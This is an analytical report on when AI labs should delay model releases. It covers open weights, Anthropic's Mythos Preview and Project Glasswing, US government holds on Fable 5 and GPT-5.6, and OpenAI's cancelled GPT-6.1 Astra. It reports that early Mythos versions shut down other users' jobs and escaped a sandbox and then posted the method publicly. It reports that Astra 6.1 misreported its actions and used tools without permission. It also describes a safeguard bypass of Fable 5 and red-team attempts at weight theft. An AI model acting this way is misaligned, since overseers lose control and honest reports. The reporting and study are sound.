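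Suppose that half of the harm in the worked example would happen anyway because of models already available. Then L falls to 50, the test is worth 1.05, and the longest worthwhile delay for an open release drops from about 12 weeks to about four. If 80 per cent of the harm would happen anyway, the test is worth nothing.

But if similar models are already public, users can also get much of the benefit from them. If half of the benefit is available elsewhere, B and the weekly loss from delay also halve, and the longest worthwhile hold goes back to about 12 weeks. The argument supports a faster release only if existing models already account for a larger share of the new model's harm than of its benefit. A developer overstates its case if it counts existing models when estimating the harm but ignores them when estimating the loss from delay.

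Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps. OpenAI's comparison between the last two versions of GPT-2 had the same weakness. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, which is what people could do with the model regardless of what else is available. K3.1 Pro's marginal risk may well have been small, but a model that builds a working attack in four cases out of five does not easily pass a test of absolute risk.

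Publishing weights also does not by itself enable everyone to use a model. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that an attacker also needs good agent software and enough computing power, though it concedes that the danger to computer systems is more tangible than earlier worries about open models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so few people could run it at home, but many more could rent the computing power. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its simulated corporate network cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

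### What people gain from having the weights

The permanence of an open release is also one of the main reasons people want it. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and no supplier can change the model or discontinue it. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, and Thinking Machines credits such work with showing how easily people can remove a model's trained refusals. Developers can also build defences from open weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) announced versions of gpt-oss that check messages against whatever safety policy an organisation chooses.

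Some of the most attractive examples don't require a frontier model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A lab could hold back its largest model for two months without affecting either. A strong model matters more in Moonshot's own example of organisations that want to check old software that seldom gets a security review.

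These benefits increase the loss from delay. If publishing the weights raised the gain from a safe model from 10 to 15, and the gain still arrived evenly over 40 weeks, each week of delay would lose 0.375. Testing first would then be worth about 2.6, and the longest worthwhile hold would fall from 12 weeks to about seven. The eight-week test would no longer be justified, although the limit would still be longer than the five weeks for the original hosted model.

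A lab may also have a reason to hold back weights after it finishes testing. Thinking Machines notes that a model can become less risky while the lab waits, as other people repair their software and build better defences. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put the gap at six to seven months. Defenders have roughly that long to prepare, if they can use the closed models in the meantime.

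## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders access first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave some defenders this kind of head start. It had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to organisations that maintain important software, rather than releasing the model generally, so that these organisations could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

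### A day of tests before staff could use it

Anthropic delayed wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review, the first time it had done so for any model. It had usually let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. But early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be much more capable than its predecessors, and the company worried that a misaligned model could do damage from inside its systems.

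Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes about a dozen assessments that alignment, interpretability and security staff ran in parallel that day. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding tools to see how the model would respond. Security specialists tried to persuade it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, and it refused. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Research leaders approved the result, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

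The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user. During a test, another version was told to escape from an isolated computer. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

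Anthropic later identified several reasons for the miss. Its automated tester was poor at imitating very long working sessions, where the company most feared trouble. One day of testing produced too few runs to catch rare behaviour, and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work the whole company would give the model. The deadline also encouraged staff to look for blatant failures. The review was still worth a day, because a bad result would have kept the model out of Anthropic's systems. But more days of the same tests would have fixed only some of these problems. Anthropic discovered the worst behaviour only by using the model under monitoring.

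### Thousands of unknown flaws

Further testing showed that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably and could use four different flaws, although the test left out some of the browser's protections. Anthropic also tested the model on 35 of the 40 puzzles in a standard hacking benchmark. It solved every one on every attempt, so the benchmark could no longer measure improvement.

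Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In one outside evaluation, however, the model failed to find a new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running untrusted software.

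On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and announced Project Glasswing, the programme through which it would share the model. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block suspicious requests, since someone testing a defence may need to write an attack. It promised up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay. Anthropic could therefore still earn some revenue from the model while withholding it from ordinary customers.

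### A decision the rules did not require

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. The card's assessment under that policy covers known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models and the automation of research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in all four areas. It withheld the model largely because of hacking, which is not one of those areas.

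A safety framework can bar a release only for dangers that someone thought to include. If Anthropic had treated its policy as a complete list of reasons to wait, it could have put Mythos Preview on sale in April. Its managers used their judgement instead, and could decide quickly because they didn't first have to agree on a threshold for hacking.

The drawback is that outsiders had no rule to hold Anthropic to. When the company delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a week in 2025, staff knew which finding would allow its release. Anthropic set no comparable test for Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release generally. It said it would offer models of the same class once its safeguards were strong enough, but did not define "strong enough". Managers who are free to hold back a model that the rules would allow them to release are also free to change their minds when a competitor launches something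 similar.

### Waiting for others to prepare

A lab may delay a release to learn more about its model or to give other people time to prepare for it. The theory of option value covers only the first reason, because it treats the consequences of release as fixed, and preparation changes them. For example, an attack that would work in April will fail in July if the target has fixed the flaw by then.

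Anthropic ran the programme mainly to help defenders prepare. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a leaked draft in which the company warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. By April, Anthropic had little doubt that the model was dangerous in the wrong hands, and another month of hacking tests probably would not have changed its decision.

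An invented example, in the same units as before, shows how such a hold can pay. A lab knows exactly what its model can do. The gain to users is still 10, and each week of delay still loses 0.25. If the lab released the model today, attackers would do harm worth 8. If it gives defenders the model first, they repair enough software to reduce that harm by about a tenth each week, so that after t weeks it is

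H(t) = 8e^(−t/10)

This lab could learn nothing from any test, so the value of information is zero. But the first week of waiting still prevents harm worth about 0.76 and loses only 0.25. Waiting remains worthwhile until another week would prevent harm worth less than 0.25, which happens after nearly 12 weeks. By then the possible harm has fallen to 2.5, and the lab is about 2.6 better off than if it had released the model immediately.

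If the lab withheld the model from defenders too, they would have to prepare with older tools. If the harm then fell by only 2.5 per cent a week, the first week of waiting would prevent about 0.2 of harm, less than the delay would lose, and the lab would do better to release immediately. On these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if defenders have the model in the meantime.

A lab that is delaying a release to allow time for repairs should choose the release date based on how quickly people are making those repairs, not on what further tests might reveal.

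### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) models this kind of hold as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by choosing a release window, the number of weeks during which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero means general release on the first day. The lab can also choose an embargo, so that neither side gets the model.

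The defender and attacker then race over one or more undiscovered flaws for 48 weekly rounds. In each round, a player can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually over about nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to identify the flaw and write an exploit.

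Each week, every step except shipping succeeds with a probability that depends on which model the player has. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week to find how both sides would play. They then subtract a penalty for each week the lab keeps the model from the attacker, and pick the window with the best result.

The weekly chances of success determine the average time each side needs. A step with a 25 per cent chance of succeeding each week, for instance, takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, at the rates Landolt and colleagues give, produces the following times.

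| Defender uses | Attacker uses | Patch ships after | Exploit ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

If the attacker and defender both move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, both get faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender moves, the defender finishes first. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the capability gap between the two sides matters more than the capability level they share.

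The paper's full results follow the same pattern. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale, and the defender ended up hardly better off. Keeping the attacker at the level of Opus 4.6 reduced the frequency to 0.26 and cut the defender's losses by more than a quarter. The best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks with two flaws in play and 12 weeks with one.

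The defender's longer list of steps cannot fully explain the attacker's advantage, though Landolt and colleagues attribute it to that. By their rates, when both sides use GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker has an exploit after about 39. The attacker moves ahead only with later models, which improved faster at writing exploits than at writing and testing patches. If a future model improved mainly at patching, releasing it to everyone at once might do defenders much less harm.

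The weekly chances are also estimates by an AI model. Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results and system cards to five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and averaged their answers. When they varied the rates within the range of the experts' answers, some period of early access was still best in 95 per cent of cases for Mythos Preview, and in at least 80 per cent for each earlier model. But all five experts ran on GPT-5.1, so they probably shared its mistakes, and their disagreement may understate the real uncertainty.

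Several other assumptions affect the answer. One is that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, which no real defender can. Landolt and colleagues argue that this does not change the choice of release, because the protection comes from the better model. Another is that the attacker cares only about causing damage and has no expenses, which makes attacks more common than they would be in practice. A third is that no rival lab can release a similar model and end the head start early.

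The 24-week figure deserves the least confidence. No public data exist on how much each week of delay loses, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one for which the best window was neither zero nor the whole period. They set the weekly loss at a twentieth of the damage one unpatched flaw does in a week, and a higher value would shorten the window. They say their model identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration. It gives a good reason to let defenders go first when a new AI model helps attackers more, but a lab could not use it to set a date.

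### What the partners fixed

The best-documented success is Mozilla's. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. According to PPC Land, Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

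The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Mozilla had not seen any bug among the 271 that an elite human researcher could not have found. The model added speed, which an attacker with the same model would also have gained. Mozilla was also very well placed to defend itself, because it controls its own code and has paid engineers to repair it.

Anthropic reported in the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. One partner, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outsiders cannot check how many of these the partners have fixed, because companies often repair their own products without announcing it.

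More information is available about open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched this code for vulnerabilities itself and keeps a public count. Coopersmith (2026) copied the early figures to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
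|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unpatched tripled. Maintainers patched about 23 a week over those months. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

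### Finding outran fixing

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, described the results as a failure. He found that after seven months, Anthropic's ledger marked as fixed only 217 of the 37,966 flaws its models had found (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Between early September and November, the number of flaws found grew by almost 12,000 and the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

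Part of this criticism depends on which count one uses. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the ledger lists 217 as "fixed", while maintainers had released patches for 629. Neither figure includes what partners repaired in their own products. The 37,966 are candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of them. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and ended its article by advertising its own products.

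Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of the company's own findings. The more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger are therefore not evidence that anyone else found the same flaws, though VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also cites them as a sign that other people do so while Anthropic's reports wait.

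Garrity's point about the work that the programme created for maintainers is better supported. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that anyone can cheaply ask a model to find a problem in code, but a maintainer then has to spend time checking whether the problem is real. Anthropic could not check its own findings fast enough either. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request reports and do the sorting themselves. By then, Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that asked for everything it had found.

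Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Each exaggerated report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a serious one.

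VulnCheck also argues that the danger was overstated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. That low number is hard to interpret, because there would be few attacks either if the flaws were never useful to attackers or if defenders had repaired them in time.

*The Oracle's Gambit* helps to explain why so few of the many flaws discovered were fixed. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the defender's speed at writing and testing patches affected losses more than any other ability tested. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but people still had to confirm them, write repairs that broke nothing else and persuade users to install them. Some maintainers even asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A few months of early access were clearly useful to Mozilla and other well-staffed organisations, but a volunteer with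 a long queue of reports would gain more from help with checking and patching than from keeping the model from attackers for another month.

### How long the lead lasted

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models in Mythos Preview's class within six to twelve months. Eight weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it still had not developed the safeguards it wanted for a general release.

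At least one rival caught up sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level to Mythos Preview on AISI's hacking tests. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6 by late July, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI had lasted less than four months. OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra generally available on 3 September, 21 weeks after Anthropic's announcement. If Anthropic had planned to follow the 24-week window from *The Oracle's Gambit*, counting from 7 April, Astra would have arrived almost three weeks before the window ended.

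However, general release did not give attackers the models' full hacking abilities. OpenAI had restricted Astra's, and Anthropic planned similar limits for its own models. Anthropic said in the April system card that its general-release models would block clearly malicious requests, such as writing a computer worm, and would usually block requests to build exploits, which defenders sometimes need. A US export-control directive later suspended access to two of its newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic opened an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for versions with fewer blocks, including Mythos 5.1, and moved the Glasswing partners into it.

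Such filters can help a lab preserve some of the defenders' advantage after general release, as long as they stop attackers and the lab can tell attackers from defenders. Ordinary customers can use the model for their own work, and the lab no longer loses most of its benefit by waiting. Landolt and colleagues leave such filters out of their game, so they may overstate how long a lab has to withhold the whole model.

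Open-weight models limit how long this advantage can last. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which would mean that one would reach the level of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, though its results do not show whether it equals Mythos Preview. Two days earlier, Anthropic still counted almost 4,500 reported flaws with no known patch.

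## GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable: holds imposed or requested by government

Anthropic chose to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, but the US government intervened in two later releases in June 2026. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models three days after launching them, and it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners first.

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

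On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Anthropic set its filters to block even many harmless cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Quartz reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

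The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. In response to these prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic did not deny that the method worked. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the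 same attack code.

If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its model back, but others should be able to repeat them easily. The government had good reason to investigate for a few days, because a bypass that works on an easy flaw might also work on a hard one that only Fable 5 could exploit. It is less clear why customers who never asked the model about security had to lose access in the meantime.

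The controls also fitted the danger poorly, because anyone who knew the prompts could use the bypass, whatever their nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian bank would have lost access.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

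A longer hold before launch might not have prevented any of this. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had already spent weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic and the government had not agreed how serious a bypass would have to be to justify a recall.

### The preview of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, the day before OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6, the press reported that two White House offices had asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken to Sam Altman the day before because he wanted to be sure that every relevant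 part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a preview with about 20 partners. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, write that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not disclose who the partners were or what kinds of organisations they were.

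Under OpenAI's own rules, the model could have gone on general sale. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol, the strongest of the three versions, had not reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not build a complete working attack without human help. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work across many kinds of request.

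CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. A White House official objected to that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

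| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export controls | Informal request |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Known concern | A bypass found at Amazon | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Time without general access | 19 days | 13 days |
| Known result | A new filter | Unspecified changes |

### What the two weeks bought

Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and praised the government's technical ability. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, which reports these remarks, does not list the changes. The report of the clearance names CAISI as the tester but does not identify any individual test or specify what result would have blocked the model's release.

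The public therefore has little basis for judging the hold. Officials gave a reason for concern but never announced what they needed to find out, whereas Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a week to answer a stated question. Given what Altman said, the changes may have closed a serious hole, or they may have been small adjustments that OpenAI could have made after launch.

AISI discovered 19 days after the launch that Sol had gone beyond a hacking exercise. If CAISI had published a list of its tests, outsiders could tell whether it had looked for this behaviour and missed it or had never looked. The next review could then have corrected the mistake.

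OpenAI said it wanted to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could finish ordinary work without the safeguards getting in the way. But about 20 partners are a small sample, and general release would have supplied far more evidence. The company also had human testers attack the safeguards for two more weeks, which could have turned up new jailbreaks.

The invented example gives a rough idea of how good the government's tests needed to be. Because GPT-5.6 was a hosted model, testing first would have avoided only the harm done before a withdrawal, which the example put at 30 per cent of the total. Two weeks of delay lose 0.5, so the tests would have had to catch at least a third of the hazardous models that OpenAI's own testing had let through:

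0.05 × s × 0.3 × 100 = 0.5, so s = 0.33

CAISI may well have done better than that, especially if it had classified methods that OpenAI lacked. No one can check this from what has been published about the clearance.

The preview could also have given defenders a head start, like Project Glasswing. But two weeks is short when many software maintainers need months to make repairs. Outsiders also can't tell whether the partners were the right defenders without knowing who they were.

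### The June order and what followed it

The request to OpenAI came while the government was still working out how to review new models. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to create a classified benchmark for hacking ability, which the National Security Agency's director would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to offer the government early access to those models.

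The order allows for up to 30 days of access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set 90 days. Under the order, this period comes before release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, so general release could come considerably later. News reports often describe the period instead as 30 days before public release. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

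Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests for outside testing. If the government tests a model while the lab is still working on it, the review may add no delay. But officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, according to Fortune (2026). This avoids testing a version that will be out of date by launch, but makes a finished model more likely to have to wait. On the same invented numbers, tests that added a full 30 days would have to catch about 70 per cent of the hazardous models that the lab had missed.

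Agencies finished the framework in early August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had decided not to publish it and had shared the details only with participating companies. People briefed on the framework said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether labs could still share models with foreign governments.

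On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an agreement that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) identify in *AISN #83* as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, by then part of SpaceX. The accord's four voluntary steps include stronger internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text left open the possibility of later making the steps law.

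The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could eventually tell a company's board that its tests are weak, but the published steps do not specify which result should delay a release, or for how long.

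### Why a government might wait longer

A government has good reason to value a hold more than a lab does. It is responsible for the hospitals and banks that an attacker might strike, so it should count all of the possible harm. In the invented example, the eight-week test was not worthwhile for a lab that counted only a tenth of that harm.

The government may also have information that it cannot share. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that US officials were worried about foreign militaries and intelligence services using AI to find flaws in software. If intelligence agencies know that a hostile state is preparing such an attack, the government may rightly estimate a much higher expected harm than the lab does. But outsiders cannot tell whether a secret reason is strong or weak. The only evidence known to have prompted the Fable directive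 was Amazon's report, which Anthropic was able to read and answer.

The strongest reason for a government to request a hold may be that each lab loses fewer customers by waiting if its competitors wait too. In June, however, the government dealt with the labs one at a time. Fable 5 came back eight days before OpenAI could make GPT-5.6 generally available, which gave Anthropic a small advantage.

Washington also has little influence over Chinese labs. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for open Chinese models such as Kimi K3. If a similar model is already available from China, holding back an American one prevents less harm and may send customers to the Chinese lab.

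Officials can also be too cautious. The public would blame them for an attack that used a model they had cleared, but few people would notice that a useful model had arrived two months late. If officials counted all of the harm but only three-quarters of the benefit, the longest wait they would consider worthwhile for the eight-week test's result in the original example would rise from about 12 weeks to more than 17. If they counted only half the benefit, releasing the model without further testing would seem to do slightly more harm than good, and they would block it by default.

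### Licensing without published rules

OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it, saying that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders and should not become the "long-term default". It described the preview as the quickest way to a broad release while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process.

Anthropic wants the government to have legal power to block unsafe releases. Amodei had called for such a law two days before the directive arrived, and the company repeated that view when it complied. It complained that the process was not transparent or fair and had no sound technical basis. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

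Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. If the company and the government had agreed on such a scale before June, they could have argued about the technique's rating before anyone switched off a model.

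Some critics go further and argue that the United States now effectively licenses AI models. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post written on the day the preview began, argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a lab must do to get approval. This makes the harm from delay harder to predict. A lab that doesn't know the standard can't prepare for it, and may hold back a safe model or spend weeks fixing something officials don't care about.

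Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme with no basis in statute, but the government stopped Fable 5 without one, by using export controls. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later. Even if nobody threatened the company, it had just seen what could happen to a lab whose model worried officials. The White House's claim that companies alone decide when to release is hard to reconcile with customer-by-customer approval. The claim also leaves nobody clearly accountable for the delay, since OpenAI and the government can each attribute it to the other.

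The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, focuses on political abuse. Conner warns that secret rules could let a president give one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or clear one company's model while holding up a competitor's. Both cases are hypothetical, but Conner also points to a real conflict, the Defense Department's months-long effort to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

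The evidence that politics drove the Fable directive is mixed. OpenAI also had to wait, even though it had signed a contract with the same department, so the administration was not singling out a company it disliked. But OpenAI had time to negotiate, while Anthropic had about an hour and a half. This may be only because Fable 5 was already in use. Outsiders cannot settle the question without seeing the government's reasons.

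Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. Conner proposes that Congress grant that power by law, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Of these safeguards, disclosure would improve later decisions most. The government could keep its intelligence secret and still publish what it wanted to learn from a hold and when the hold would end, and afterwards publish what changed.

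## GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that was cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its next major model, and named the model's faults. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI apparently cancelled the release without any request from the government.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Wall Street Journal article that broke the news, reported that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when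 that might be unsafe.

Each fault makes the other more serious. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, and the model finds a colleague's password in a file and uses it to get into a server. If the model reports only that the program now works, the user won't know to change the password or apologise.

OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1 Astra's test scores or said which tests it did badly on. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for a different model, lists the kinds of alignment test the company runs, including checks on whether a model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

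### Delayed or cancelled?

An Associated Press story, published by Japan Today as *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described the decision as a delay. The Journal called it a cancellation, and OpenAI's account supports the Journal. The company said it had "chosen not to release" the model, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Zeff reported that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models instead.

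Later releases also suggest that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI sold other models under the 6.1 name, including GPT-6.1 Sol, but the next Astra it released was GPT-6.2.

The word "delay" does fit the wider product line. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, which is the model produced by the first and longest stage of training, before the lab shapes its behaviour. OpenAI therefore cancelled one finished version but kept the base model, and customers had to wait longer for a better Astra.

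### A test result that changed the plan

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of information changing a release decision. OpenAI had finished the model and planned to launch it within days or weeks. Its researchers ran tests that could have supported the launch, but the results were bad and the company cancelled the model.

Each of the earlier cases lacks at least one of these elements. OpenAI kept to its schedule for GPT-2 even after other groups had reproduced the model. Anthropic spent an extra week testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could have stopped the release, but the result allowed it. After OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was critically dangerous in cybersecurity, it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview largely because of what testing revealed, but it had no announced launch to cancel.

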